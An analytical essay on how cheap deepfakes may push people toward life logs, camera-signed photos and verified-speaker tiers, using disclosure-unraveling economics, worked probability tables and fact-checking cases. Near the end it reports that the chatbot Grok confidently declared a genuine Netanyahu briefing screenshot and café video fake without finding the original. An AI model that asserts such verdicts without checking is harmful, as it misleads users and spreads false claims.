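# Does cheap fabrication push societies toward self-surveillance and credentialed speech?

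## What cheap fabrication does to proof

Fabrication means making a false photo, recording, video or document that passes for real. Courts have always had to deal with it, but a good forgery used to take skill and time. Generative AI, software that produces pictures, sound and video from a written description or a single image, has made both nearly unnecessary. Honest people may now need extra proof that they are honest, such as a log of their own movements, a camera that signs its pictures, or a verified identity. The worry is that such proof will start as optional and become required, so that a society protects itself from fakes by watching its members more closely and listening mainly to those with credentials. *Deepfakes*, by the American law professors Chesney and Citron, set out a version of this worry in February 2018, about two months after AI-made imitations of real people first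 drew wide attention.

### Why recordings settled disputes

Most of what people know about public events they take on trust from others. In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020), the philosopher Regina Rini argued that recordings have long worked as a backstop for that trust. Sometimes a recording directly corrects a lie. For months in 1974, Richard Nixon denied any foreknowledge of the Watergate cover-up, and his aides repeated the denial in public. He then handed over a tape from June 1972 on which he ordered the CIA to interfere in the FBI's inquiry, and he resigned within weeks. More often no recording surfaces, but the chance that one might keeps people careful about what they say. Rini thinks this second effect matters more. It also applies to ordinary people, at least when they talk about things that happened in public, where a stranger may have filmed them on a phone.

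In 2018, a reporter accused Junichi Fukuda, a senior official in Japan's finance ministry, of sexual harassment. He denied it, and she released audio from her phone. Fukuda said the voice perhaps sounded like his, but that he could not tell because he only heard his own voice through his body. The public was unconvinced, and he soon resigned. An official in his position could now claim much more plausibly that the voice was a clone. In one study cited by the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, listeners mistook AI voice clones for the real speaker 80% of the time.

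Recordings counted as stronger evidence than testimony because viewers did not have to trust whoever held the camera. Cardiff University's *Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography* compares video to an extension of the viewer's own eyes, because a viewer may notice things the person filming did not. Once convincing fakes are easy to make, viewers have to ask who made a clip and why, and video carries no more weight than testimony. People must then rely "only on the reputation of the messenger", as Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) summarized Rini's view.

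Habgood-Coote (2023) argued in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse* that deepfakes are much less alarming once we see how far trust in recordings depends on social norms, and that doctored photographs have a long history. If so, newsrooms and courts can recover much of that trust by tightening their own practices, without new hardware. This seems right as a reply to the more apocalyptic predictions, but it is weaker at accounting for how easy fabrication has become. Norms hold because breaking them damages the offender's reputation, and someone who can post dozens of fakes in an afternoon from an anonymous account has no reputation at stake.

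### The price of a fake

*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tests how well people can tell real video from generated video, using 271 real and 2,420 generated clips. Each clip is silent, lasts five seconds and shows one person speaking to a camera, an interviewer or a press room. The fastest freely downloadable generator in the study, LTX 2.3, made a clip in about three minutes on one data-center graphics chip. Volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, spotted 52.6% of the fakes and wrongly called 24% of the genuine clips fake. When LTX 2.3 started from the first frame of a real video, viewers flagged only 25.2% of its output, so those fakes passed as real about as often as genuine footage did. Sound and longer clips might have helped viewers spot them.

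Software did little better. The team tried nine published detectors, all trained on older face-swap fakes, and the best scored 69.7 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Retraining that detector on one new generator's output raised its score above 93 for three commercial generators, but retraining it on a different generator's output lowered its average score. A detector can catch up with the tools it has been trained on, but how well it then handles the next tool is partly luck.

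How well people spot fakes varies a lot with the material. In *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim, 2026), 87 people judged 36 clips and recognized real footage 64% of the time and text-to-video fakes 43% of the time. Yet they caught 79% of the clips animated from a still image, the technique that fooled people most in DF26. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) tested 136 lay people on the kind of photographs that turn up in consumer disputes, such as spoiled food and dented cars, and they did no better than chance against the two strongest image generators. General-purpose AI models that took the same test never called a genuine photo fake, but they caught only about 6% of the fakes from the hardest generator. Customers have already allegedly claimed refunds with AI-altered pictures of rotten goods, and a California court has rejected an AI-generated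 video that purported to show a real witness and punished its submission.

### The accused and the witness

When fabrication is cheap, a person accused on the basis of a fake clip must show that it is fake, and a witness who filmed a real event must show that the footage is real.

To refute a fake, the accused needs time and evidence. *Deep Fakes* (Chesney and Citron, 2019) describes "decisional chokepoints", such as the eve of an election or the hour before a sports draft, when a fake can cause harm before anyone has time to answer it. In 2018 someone altered an image of Emma González, a survivor of the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, so that she seemed to be tearing up the US Constitution instead of a shooting target. Fact-checkers could respond quickly because the original was already in wide circulation. A person whom a fake places at a meeting that never took place has no original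 to produce, but a record of where they really were would help.

Chesney and Citron call the benefit a guilty person gets from being able to dismiss genuine evidence as fake the "liar's dividend", and they noted that it grows as the public learns about fakes. The skepticism that protects the falsely accused therefore also makes truthful witnesses harder to believe, and no public awareness campaign can avoid this trade-off.

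It is less clear how much liars gain by calling real evidence fake. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five survey experiments with over 15,000 American adults, using real political scandals and invented rebuttals. When the scandal was presented as a written report, politicians who falsely called it fake gained more support than those who stayed silent or apologized. The false claims largely failed when the scandal was shown on video. A similar denial also met with distrust in Sudan in July 2023, when the politician Mubarak Ardol dismissed a leaked recording of himself as AI-generated. Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, coded 105 of the most-liked replies to his statement on X and found that 91.4% expressed distrust and 1.9% expressed belief.

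Both results are reassuring but old. Schiff and colleagues published before any of the seven generators in DF26 came out. Many of the Sudanese commenters rejected Ardol's story because the recording had inside jokes, local slang and overlapping voices, which they thought no AI could produce. That was a sensible reason in 2023 but is a poor one now. Mohamed also found that people mostly judged a clip by whether they trusted its source and liked its politics, which suggests a denial will work best on those who already want to believe it.

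In court, the denial can be useful even if it persuades nobody. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (Dashti, 2026) examines the International Criminal Court, where a commander confronted with video of an unlawful order can say that someone cloned the audio. That claim is free to make, but answering it can take the original file, platform records, laboratory work and an expert, which a local journalist or a victims' group may not be able to afford. Yet requiring proof of forgery before hearing the objection would shut out poor defendants with honest doubts. As a compromise, Dashti proposes that whoever objects must give a concrete reason to suspect the particular item, without having to prove it fake.

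Disputes of this kind now follow major events. After a Tomahawk missile hit an Iranian elementary school in February 2026 and killed more than 150 people, President Trump suggested that somebody else might have fired it, and Iran released video as evidence that the missile was American. CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (2026) opened with the case. A government at war has strong motives to fabricate footage, but the footage it releases may still be genuine.

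Both the accused and the witness must have their proof before they know they will need it. The accused cannot go back and record last Tuesday, and a witness who did not sign a picture when it was taken cannot add that signature a week later. Anyone who takes the risk seriously therefore has a reason to collect proof all the time.

### What a signed photo shows

Provenance is the recorded origin and editing history of a file. Dashti uses the word more broadly, for an item's whole documented path from the event to the courtroom. In either sense, a picture with perfect provenance can still mislead. The Zapruder film of John Kennedy's assassination is authentic, but Rini recounts a journalist's theory that it misled the official investigation because the first shot came before Zapruder started filming.

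Suppose a woman photographs a flooded bridge with a camera that signs its pictures. The camera holds a secret number, the private key, and anyone may have the matching public key. When she takes the picture, the camera computes a short fingerprint of it and uses the private key to turn that fingerprint into a code, the digital signature, which travels with the file. An editor's software computes the fingerprint again from the picture it received and uses the public key to check that the signature matches. The check fails if anyone has changed even one signed pixel.

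A forger can make a pair of keys too, so the editor needs to know whose public key this is. A certificate is a statement by a recognized authority that a public key belongs to a given device, program or organization. The authority signs the certificate, which binds the key to its owner, according to the *Public key certificate* entry from NIST, the US government's standards institute. The editor's software accepts signatures only from the certificate authorities on its trust list. Web browsers already work this way. Before an authority certifies a website, it checks that the applicant controls the domain name, and the browser accepts the certificate because it recognizes the authority. If a thief extracts the camera's private key, the authority can revoke the certificate, and checking software then stops accepting signatures made with that key.

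The main standard for attaching such a record to a media file comes from an industry body, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and the signed record is called a Content Credential. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *trust lists* page, one checking tool displays the certificate owner's name and the time of signing if the signer's certificate traces back to a recognized list, and a different message if it doesn't.

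So the editor learns that these pixels came from a camera of a certain make and that nobody has changed them since, but not whether the camera was pointing at a bridge or a print of one, or whether the caption names the right river. C2PA explains that a valid credential means the record is well formed, free from tampering and signed by someone on a known trust list, and implies no judgment that the provenance data is "true". The editor learns even less from a missing credential. Most witnesses in war zones use ordinary phones, and messaging apps may strip out the data attached to a file, so Dashti argues that no court should reject a file just because it has no credential.

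A digital signature also lets a recipient show a third party that the claimed signer made it (Chen, Moody and colleagues, 2023, *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*). A merchant wants this from a contract, but a protester whose signed photo falls into police hands does not. C2PA's standard leaves out the photographer's name unless someone adds an identity assertion, an optional entry that names the person or organization behind the file. But if one key signs everything a camera takes, anyone holding two of its pictures can tell that they came from the same camera. This linkability can expose someone whom no single file names.

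### Three answers

A life log is a continuous record of a person's location, surroundings or activity, kept by that person or by a service. Someone accused on the basis of a fabricated clip can use the log to show that they were somewhere else. The log has to be nearly complete to be useful, because a gap at the time in question looks worse than no log at all, and someone else has to vouch that the person it records did not edit it. Chesney and Citron expected companies to sell such a service and employers to ask for it.

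Signing inside the device helps the witness because the phone or camera signs the picture at capture, before anyone can alter the file. Some systems add device attestation, in which a remote server confirms that the phone's hardware and software are unmodified. This shuts out people who have altered their phones for any reason. The newest example of signing inside the device is Apple's Reference Image, announced in September 2026. Gregory (2026) writes in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* that the camera sensor signs its raw data before the data leaves the hardware, and that the owner has to choose the mode.

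A verified-source tier gives some people a mark, wider reach or a legal privilege because somebody has checked their identity or standing. The check applies to the speaker rather than the file, and in effect it turns the speaker's reputation into an administrative category. Such a tier costs little and works for text, where camera signatures don't help. But it fits badly with pseudonymous reporters, who have no identity to submit for checking, though they may have built a very good reputation under a lasting name that is not their legal one.

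### Four questions

Some early advocates of tools for authenticating photos and video were also among the first to warn about them. Around 2011 WITNESS, a human rights nonprofit, and the Guardian Project began building apps for trustworthy photo and video capture, because officials and others kept claiming that real footage from places like Syria was false. Those apps became ProofMode, and the two groups argued for an "Eyewitness Mode" on every camera. In 2019 Sam Gregory of WITNESS, who had worked on this effort, warned in Axios' *A digital breadcrumb trail for deepfakes* that if authentication became the norm, it would in practice exclude people in the Global South, people with modified phones, and probably women and people in rural areas. Axios described a possible "bifurcated world" in which some pictures carry a green checkmark and the rest are doubted. One of the start-ups it covered,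 Serelay, was already saving about 100 sensor readings with every photo, including location.

Chesney and Citron's own fear was an "unraveling of privacy". Unraveling is the process by which voluntary disclosure becomes compulsory in effect, because people read silence as having something to hide. It is only one part of the larger claim about self-surveillance and credentialed speech, and the parts can come apart. A signing camera could reach every pocket and stay optional. An insurer could insist on signed photos from its customers while nobody else cared. The claim needs four separate questions:

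- Do life logs, signing devices and verified tiers spread? People can worry about fakes for years and never switch anything on.
- Do they become compulsory, whether through a law, a contract or unraveling? The test is what happens to someone who declines.
- Do they concentrate power? Somebody keeps the trust list, stores the logs and hands out the marks, and can also refuse, revoke or look.
- Do they endanger people who cannot be named? A dissident or a pseudonymous reporter can lose by using the proof, which may identify them, and by going without it, which may leave them disbelieved.

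## Predicting when an optional proof becomes expected

A proof can become compulsory without any law if people think badly enough of those who don't offer it. Around 1980, economists worked out how this happens in markets. *Unraveling Privacy* (Peppet, 2011) applied their reasoning to personal information, with car insurance and job applications in mind. Some of its assumptions change when the problem is fake media, and this affects who comes under pressure to offer proof.

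### From oranges to people

Peppet starts with an example from economists, a sealed crate of oranges. The seller knows how many oranges are inside, but the buyer knows only that the crate holds at most 100 and cannot open it before the sale because the oranges would rot in transport. The buyer will count them on delivery, and the seller faces stiff penalties for lying but has no duty to say anything. A seller with 100 oranges announces the number, because a buyer who hears nothing will assume there are fewer and pay less. Silence now means 99 at most, so the seller with 99 speaks up too, and so on down to the seller with one.

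The process is faster if buyers value each crate whose seller stays silent at the average for all such crates. Suppose every number of oranges from 1 to 100 is equally likely. A silent seller's crate is then valued at 50.5 oranges, so every seller with 51 or more gains by speaking. The remaining crates hold 25.5 oranges on average, so every seller with 26 or more speaks. After seven rounds, only the seller with one orange is still silent. Half of the sellers would have earned more if everyone had stayed silent, but none of them can bring that about alone.

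Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published general versions of this result in 1981. *Public Goods, Social Pressure, and the Choice Between Privacy and Publicity* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2010) summarizes it: if disclosure is free and credible, everyone discloses. The result holds only if the audience can check claims, lying carries a penalty, disclosing is cheap, and the audience knows that the silent person has the information and holds the silence against them.

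Peppet thought that digital technology was starting to meet these conditions for people. One American insurer gave drivers up to 25% off their premiums if they let it put a monitor in the car. At first only careful drivers would accept, but the insurer could then assume that anyone who refused was a bad driver. Peppet imagined a "personal prospectus", a collection of verified records from a person's employer, bank, doctors and body sensors that the person could share with anyone in one click. Each record would carry its issuer's digital signature. A life log would fit easily into this collection.

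Most privacy scholars had proposed giving people more control over their data. Peppet objected that control "is itself the undoing of their privacy", because others can ask people to disclose the data they control. His clearest example was a company installing iris scanners around the city of León in Mexico. Convicted criminals had to enroll, and everyone else could choose. An executive predicted that everyone would join, because "opting out actually puts more of a flag on you".

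### What stops the process

Many markets never unravel. Peppet reviewed the known reasons and concluded that most would do little to protect privacy, but these reasons look stronger for logs and signed pictures than he expected them to be for insurance.

The simplest obstacle is that people may find disclosure expensive or dislike being watched. People selling cars on eBay post photos of the bodywork, which are easy to take and which the buyer can check on delivery, but they disclose less as disclosure gets more expensive. *Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) has since measured the reluctance to be watched in Peppet's own example, using an opt-in monitoring program at a large American car insurer. Safer drivers did choose monitoring, as the theory predicts, but many customers were so reluctant that the insurer had to offer large discounts, and the unmonitored group did not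 unravel. The data covered more than a million customers between 2012 and 2016, and the average customer would implicitly have paid $93 to avoid monitoring, according to the NBER's summary of the study, *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market* (2021). The study covers one firm's program, and the tracking was temporary. A life log that runs all the time should meet more reluctance, whereas a camera that signs automatically requires almost nothing of its owner.

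Daughety and Reinganum found a less obvious drawback of giving up privacy, since people who can be observed start acting for their audience. If others could observe treatment for drug abuse, for example, people would get less of it than they need. In their model, giving up privacy is free, but only some people do it, because those who do end up changing how they live to suit the audience. Keeping a log as insurance against false accusations has the same drawback. The log also records visits to a clinic or a union meeting, so an owner who wants to keep a visit private must either skip it or leave a gap in the log.

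Silence may also have an innocent explanation. A seller who doesn't know how many oranges are in a crate can't prove the number, so the buyer can't tell ignorance from concealment. Peppet thought this excuse would rarely help individuals, because an insurer knows that drivers know how they drive. But a photo can lack a signature for innocent reasons. The witness may have used an ordinary phone that doesn't sign photos, or a signing camera whose signature was later lost, since screenshots, re-encoding and most upload routes strip Content Credentials, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

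Audiences may also overlook silence or misread it. Before American law required nutrition labels, low-fat salad dressings carried them and fattier ones did not, but shoppers couldn't tell the very fatty unlabeled dressings from the moderately fatty ones. Social norms can also make silence harder to interpret. At colleges that made SAT scores optional, Black and female applicants often withheld good scores, perhaps because many of them considered the test unfair. Peppet doubted that such norms would protect information with real economic value.

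### The accused without a log

How much suspicion does a missing proof deserve? The numbers in this part and the next two are invented to illustrate the reasoning and are not estimates.

Take 1,000 people who appear in clips that seem to show them doing something wrong. Some clips are real and the people in them are guilty. The others are fakes of innocent people. Let g be the share who are guilty, and q the share of the innocent who have a usable log that clears them. Assume for now that no guilty person has such a log. If g is 10% and q is 90%, there are 100 guilty people without logs and 900 innocent people, of whom 90 have no log. That leaves 190 people without a log, 100 of them guilty, so the chance that a person without a log is guilty is 53%. In general:

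chance of guilt given no log = g / (g + (1−g)(1−q))

| Innocent people with a usable log (q) | Chance of guilt without a log, g = 10% | Chance of guilt without a log, g = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 18% | 2% |
| 90% | 53% | 9% |
| 99% | 92% | 50% |

In the table, when half of all innocent people keep logs, a person without one looks only slightly more suspicious than before. Suspicion jumps between 90% and 99% adoption. A missing log multiplies the odds of guilt by 1/(1−q), which is 2 at 50% adoption, 10 at 90% and 100 at 99%. Life logs could therefore be common for years without doing much harm to people who avoid them, then become nearly obligatory within a short time. With the crate of oranges, by contrast, the first announcement already hurts the silent sellers.

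Cheap fabrication works against this pressure because it adds fake clips of innocent people, which lowers g. If g drops from 10% to 1%, the chance that someone without a log is guilty falls from 53% to 9% at 90% adoption, and adoption has to reach 99% before that chance reaches 50%. A viewer who knows that most such clips are fake has little reason to ask anyone for an alibi.

One problem with taking comfort from this is that more innocent people will have to answer accusations. Suppose 100 guilty people appear in clips each year and nobody keeps a log. At g = 10% there are also 900 innocent people, each under 10% suspicion. At g = 1% there are 9,900, each under 1% suspicion. The total suspicion on innocent people hardly changes (90 against 99), but eleven times as many have to deal with a false clip, and some of them will want a log just to end the argument quickly.

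Viewers may also fail to update their estimates. If the true figure is 1% and the audience still assumes 10%, people without logs face 53% suspicion when 9% would be correct. Viewers in the DF26 experiment flagged only about a quarter of the hardest fakes, so an audience that judges by eye will probably overestimate how many clips are real.

### The witness without a signature

For a witness, let f be the share of pictures of some kind of event that are fake, and q the share of real ones that reach the viewer with a valid signature. Assume that fakes are never signed. Then:

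chance that an unsigned picture is fake = f / (f + (1−f)(1−q))

| Pictures that are fake (f) | Nobody signs (q = 0%) | Half of real pictures signed (q = 50%) | Most signed (q = 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 18% | 53% |
| 30% | 30% | 46% | 81% |
| 50% | 50% | 67% | 91% |

The same formula applies here, but on these assumptions cheap fabrication has the opposite effect. Each fake clip of a person adds an innocent person to the pool of the accused, which reduces the pressure on the accused to offer proof. Each fake picture of an event adds to the pictures that honest witnesses have to compete with, which increases the pressure on witnesses to sign theirs. If half of genuine pictures are signed, the chance that an unsigned picture is fake rises from 18% to 67% as f rises from 10% to 50%.

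The witness also feels the pressure earlier. If half of all pictures are fake, signing cuts the first signer's chance of being dismissed from 50% to zero, even if nobody else signs. Keeping a log when g = 1% gains a person only one percentage point. If the theory is right, signed pictures should become expected well before life logs do, and in the places where fakes are most common, such as wars and disputed elections.

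Only signatures that reach the viewer count toward q. Suppose half of all real pictures are signed at capture but four in five of those lose their credentials on the way. Only 10% of real pictures then arrive signed, and with f at 50%, an unsigned picture is 53% likely to be fake, compared with 67% if no signatures were lost. Platforms that strip credentials therefore accidentally protect people without signing cameras from some suspicion. Fixing this would help witnesses who have signing cameras but make other witnesses' pictures more suspect.

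Viewers can also use what they know about the sender. If only one in twenty pictures from a pseudonymous reporter would be fake, f is 5% for that reporter, and at 50% signing the chance that an unsigned picture is fake is about 10%. A good record therefore gives viewers much of the assurance a signature would. A bystander who posts once has no such record, and bystanders film many of the events that matter most.

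### If proofs can be forged

The argument so far assumes that guilty people never have logs and fakes never have signatures, and neither assumption is realistic. The cryptography is rarely the weak point. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (2026) treats forging a credential as computationally infeasible under standard assumptions, and identifies the weakness as how easily someone can strip or replace one. A forger can also photograph a fake on a good screen with a genuine signing camera, which produces a valid signature without any technical forgery. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a critique of the C2PA standard, criticizes some of the standard's advocates for promising more than its specifications do.

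Let s be the share of fakes that carry a valid signature, and keep f and q at 50%. The chance that an unsigned picture is fake becomes f(1−s) / (f(1−s) + (1−f)(1−q)), and the chance that a signed one is fake becomes fs / (fs + (1−f)q). If s is 5%, a signed picture goes from certainly real to 9% likely to be fake, while the chance that an unsigned one is fake only falls from 67% to 66%. If s is 20%, the figures are 29% and 62%. A modest amount of forgery therefore makes signed pictures much less reliable while barely reducing the suspicion that falls on unsigned ones. The signature stops carrying information only when fakes are signed as often as real pictures, which makes signed and unsigned pictures both 50% likely to be fake.

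The same applies to logs, and cheating is easier because a guilty person can leave their phone at home with a friend. With g at 10% and q at 90%, suppose half of the guilty have a log that seems to clear them. A person without a log is then 36% likely to be guilty instead of 53%, and a person with one is 6% likely to be guilty instead of 0%.

Differences in security between signing devices make credentials harder for viewers to interpret. C2PA is defining security levels for the certificates behind credentials, so that a signature from a well-protected camera can count for more than one from an ordinary app. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) warned in February that nobody had yet written guidance on how those levels should affect what people see. If each platform picks its own display, the same picture may look trustworthy on one and doubtful on another. Privacy is also at risk,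 because the obvious response to forged proofs is to demand stronger ones, with more sensors and less room for the owner to edit.

### Do audiences hold silence against people?

Actual people seem to be much less suspicious of silence than the careful reasoner described above. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory game in which one player held private information and chose whether to reveal it to another. Players revealed good news but withheld bad news, whereas the theory predicts that they would reveal both. Withholding could work because many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence, and they needed repeated feedback to learn. A column at VoxEU, an economics site, concluded that policymakers should help customers understand silence. That is good advice for food labels, but for photos it could go badly, because it would teach the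 public to distrust witnesses whose phones don't sign their photos.

Research on media labels has mostly tested how people respond to a missing warning, not a missing proof. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts, half of them AI-made or AI-altered. For some participants, half of the AI images carried a label reading either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". On a scale from 0 to 1, the labels lowered belief that the event in a labeled image had happened by about 0.09 and raised belief in unlabeled images by about 0.02. The increase seemed to be mainly for genuine photos, though the study was too small to be sure. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), another study of AI labels, also found that people relied on whether a label was present. Once some posts had labels, people were more likely to believe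 false claims illustrated with unlabeled AI images. Explaining the rules may not help much. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reviews earlier work on credibility warnings in which unflagged items still gained credibility after researchers told participants how the labeling worked.

So when platforms label fakes, people take the absence of a label as reassurance, which is the opposite of unraveling. Labels that mark pictures as real could reverse this, but the evidence on them is thinner. Trattner, Forstner and colleagues (2026), in *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries*, showed 6,114 adults in the United States, Britain and Norway previews of news articles with four levels of credential. A full panel listing the photographer, date, place, edits and checks raised trust in the outlet by 0.5 points on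 a seven-point scale compared with no credential. The logo alone raised it by 0.13 points and had no effect for American outlets. Outlets with a poor reputation gained slightly more than trusted ones.

That is a reward for showing proof, but unraveling requires a penalty for lacking it. The experiment did not isolate whether a picture without credentials loses credibility once the pictures around it have them. It also displayed the labels prominently, used mostly dull financial stories, and filled in some of the credential details by hand. An earlier experiment, Feng and colleagues' *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023), compared an ordinary social media feed with one where people could look up each item's provenance. Trattner and colleagues report that the credentials helped people spot manipulated content but also reduced trust in credible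 sources. Honest publishers can apparently lose some trust when checking becomes routine.

Ordinary photos may already be losing credibility. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) gave 2,870 British adults the same article with either a news agency's photo or a matching AI image. Average demand for the outlet's newsletter barely changed. But many participants thought the real photo was synthetic, and this belief cut both demand and the outlet's perceived quality by about ten percentage points. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicion in Amazon reviews, cites research in which people distrusted AI text only when they thought they were looking at a mixture of human and machine writing. It describes Amazon as such a mixture, where readers can doubt any title without verifiable provenance. In the terms used above, the public has begun to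 raise its estimate of f, even if it hasn't yet learned to look for a signature.

People are most likely to punish missing proof when they judge many cases and later learn how they turned out. Peppet similarly expected insurers to interpret silence more shrewdly than consumers do. A refund department that handles thousands of photos of damaged goods can find out that unsigned ones are fraudulent more often and start requiring signatures. An insurer or a news agency that buys from freelancers can do the same. A person scrolling through a feed hardly ever learns whether yesterday's picture was real. The first demands for proof should therefore come from institutions, through contracts and upload forms, and public opinion may follow much later or not at all.

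### Laws against asking

Peppet sorted the rules legislators can use against unraveling into three kinds. A "don't ask" rule forbids asking for the information, as American law forbids employers to ask job applicants about disabilities. Such rules rarely stop unraveling, because applicants with good news volunteer it. One of Peppet's students was frustrated that another woman was telling every interviewer she didn't plan to have children for five years, which put pressure on the other women to say the same. A ban on asking for life logs would have the same problem once some of the accused produced theirs unprompted.

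A "don't tell" rule forbids the disclosure itself. Banks, for example, may not publicize the results of their official examinations, because healthy banks would advertise theirs and customers would withdraw their money from the others. It is hard to imagine a free country applying such a rule to individuals, and Peppet thought a broad version would be unconstitutional in the United States. It would also be absurd to forbid a falsely accused person to prove where they were.

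That leaves "don't use" rules, which let the information circulate but require the decision-maker to ignore it. Peppet considered these the most promising. In American criminal trials, a defendant who doesn't testify can have the judge tell jurors to draw no conclusion from that choice, and a similar instruction could cover a missing life log. Congress also barred health insurers from using genetic test results, so that people with good results could not make everyone else look sick. But careful people lose a reward they could have earned, and Peppet expected them to fight such rules. For photos, such a rule could bind a court or an insurer, but it could not make the public ignore what it notices.

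The American law professor Frank Pasquale, who reviewed Peppet's article for the online journal Jotwell in 2012, accepted its diagnosis and looked for remedies outside privacy law. He argued that if disclosure is hard to stop, governments can make it less damaging. Health privacy, for example, matters less when insurers have to cover everyone. He also suggested that companies and governments that demand openness should have to live under the same scrutiny. Mutual scrutiny works better for the log than for the signature. A police force that asks for location records could keep and release its own, but that wouldn't help a witness who is worried that the police may learn who took the picture.

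Peppet was unsure whether legislators would act at all, since each small step toward disclosure looks harmless. But he found that they sometimes moved quickly. California, New York and Connecticut restricted car rental companies' use of GPS trackers soon after the first complaints, and several states banned employers from requiring implanted chips before employers had a chance to try it. Legislators could picture both practices. A demand for location logs would probably provoke the same reaction, but a claims process that handles signed photos faster than unsigned ones might not.

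## Checking an event without credentials

Journalists and investigators were checking disputed pictures long before cameras could sign them, and most of what they check is still unsigned. A life log or a signed file takes away some of its owner's privacy, so it is only worthwhile if it does something ordinary checking can't, or does it sooner or more cheaply.

### The steps of a check

An investigator starts by looking for the earliest copy of a clip. Platforms usually compress a clip again each time someone reposts it, which loses detail, and people add crops, captions and logos. The earliest copy shows the most, and whoever posted it may still have the camera's original file. The usual method is to run a reverse image search on a few still frames to find earlier pictures like them. This alone settles many cases, because false videos are often real footage of something else. In late October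 2026, a blurry clip spread as footage of an attack on the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, the day after an election. According to Lead Stories' *Video Does NOT Show Attack On Netanyahu In October 2026* (2026), it showed the politician Ahmed Dogan in Bulgaria in 2013.

Investigators next work out the place and time. They compare rooflines, signs and trees with maps, satellite images and older photos, and they estimate the hour from shadows or a visible clock. Local knowledge matters a great deal. Hamilton and Okeowo (2025), in *Digital Evidence*, describe how members of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in Myanmar, catalogued videos of the army's 2017 attacks on their villages. Google Maps used the government's names for the villages, and the army had razed some of them and built bases on the land. People who remembered where those villages had stood went there and sent back coordinates.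 An outsider could easily have mistaken Alel Chaung and Aley Chaung, which are separate places, for two spellings of the same name.

The investigator then looks for other recordings of the same event by people who could not have worked together. Footage from other phones on a street could contradict a faked clip of it, but this check is impossible if only one person filmed the event. Sam Gregory of WITNESS told Chowdhury (2026) in March, in *Is The Israeli PM Alive?*, that generators could not yet fake an arbitrary scene in a real place with full consistency. The advantage this gives investigators will probably shrink.

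Questioning the source means asking who filmed the clip, where they stood, whether they have footage from the minutes before and after, and who gains from it. These questions can put a witness in danger, and some capture apps for human rights work try to reduce that risk. Tal Hagin, an analyst who investigates wartime footage, adjusts the standard of proof to the source. He told Chowdhury that showing a random TikTok video to be AI-generated is very different from showing that a video on an official government account is.

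Forensic analysts examine the file itself. Scientific American's *The new forensic science of proving what's real* describes an invented murder case set in 2030, in which an analyst examines a security video that seems to show the accused shooting a man. The analyst first computes the file's fingerprint and works only on a copy, so that nobody can say the examination changed it. A faint pulse of light at the edge of a wall shows that somebody filmed a screen with a phone, because the phone and the screen refresh at different rates. The gunman's jacket and hands have the coarse grain of security camera footage, but his face is smoother. The analyst also measures the camera's height and angle in the alley and calculates that the gunman is three inches taller than the accused.

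A jury can follow clues like these, whereas an automatic detector only gives a score, which is easy to misread. Suppose a detector catches 70% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of genuine clips, and one clip in ten is fake. Out of 1,000 clips, it flags 70 fakes and 90 genuine ones, so a flagged clip is more likely to be genuine than fake. If someone runs a genuine clip through ten such detectors whose mistakes are unrelated, there is a 65% chance that at least one will flag it.

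The last step is to say what remains uncertain. For instance, matching a café's interior shows where a video was shot but not on what day.

### Netanyahu's proof of life

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. In the second week, people on social media began to claim that Netanyahu was dead. *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media* (Tuquero, 2026) reconstructs how the claim grew. On March 9, people posted footage of an unrelated fire and said that an Iranian missile had killed his brother. Two American envoys had canceled a visit, and on March 11 Netanyahu missed a military cabinet meeting. The same day, someone posted a video of a man who looked like him lying on rubble. It was probably AI-generated, since two of the workers in it melted together and another vanished.

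On March 12 he gave his first press briefing of the war, speaking with reporters by video link. A low-resolution screenshot seemed to show six fingers on his right hand. Early image generators were notorious for extra fingers, so people concluded that the briefing was AI-generated and Netanyahu was dead. One post with this claim drew nearly five million views, according to Chopra (2026), in *What's real anymore?*

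Fact-checkers answered quickly. Thompson (2026), in *Video Does NOT Show Netanyahu With Six Fingers On His Right Hand*, noticed that several news channels' logos covered the screenshot and nearly hid the logo of Israel's Government Press Office, which had the original video on its YouTube channel. At 34 seconds, Netanyahu points with both index fingers, and a crease in his palm briefly casts a shadow that looks like an extra finger. The frames before and after show five fingers. Tuquero (2026), in *No, Netanyahu didn't have six fingers during his press conference*, added that several news outlets had reported on the briefing.

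On March 13 a user asked Grok, the chatbot built into X, about the screenshot. Grok replied that six fingers were "a classic AI artifact" and that no matching video turned up from the French channel BFM TV or any mainstream outlet. It had failed at the first step of a check, finding the original video, which had been on YouTube since the day before. Many users took its answer as confirmation that the screenshot was fake.

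Netanyahu's team posted a second video on March 15, from the Sataf café in Jerusalem. He ordered coffee, joked about the rumor and held up both hands. Viewers objected that the coffee didn't move, that a pocket warped, that stains vanished (the video had a cut), and that a screen on the counter showed the year 2024. According to Gujarat Samachar's *'AI-generated' Netanyahu video fuels fresh internet speculation*, Grok's answer this time included the words "nothing like this real event exists". Community Notes, which X users write to correct posts, repeated some of the viewers' theories. Others shared one detector's result that the clip was 96.9% AI-generated, though other detectors gave conflicting results.

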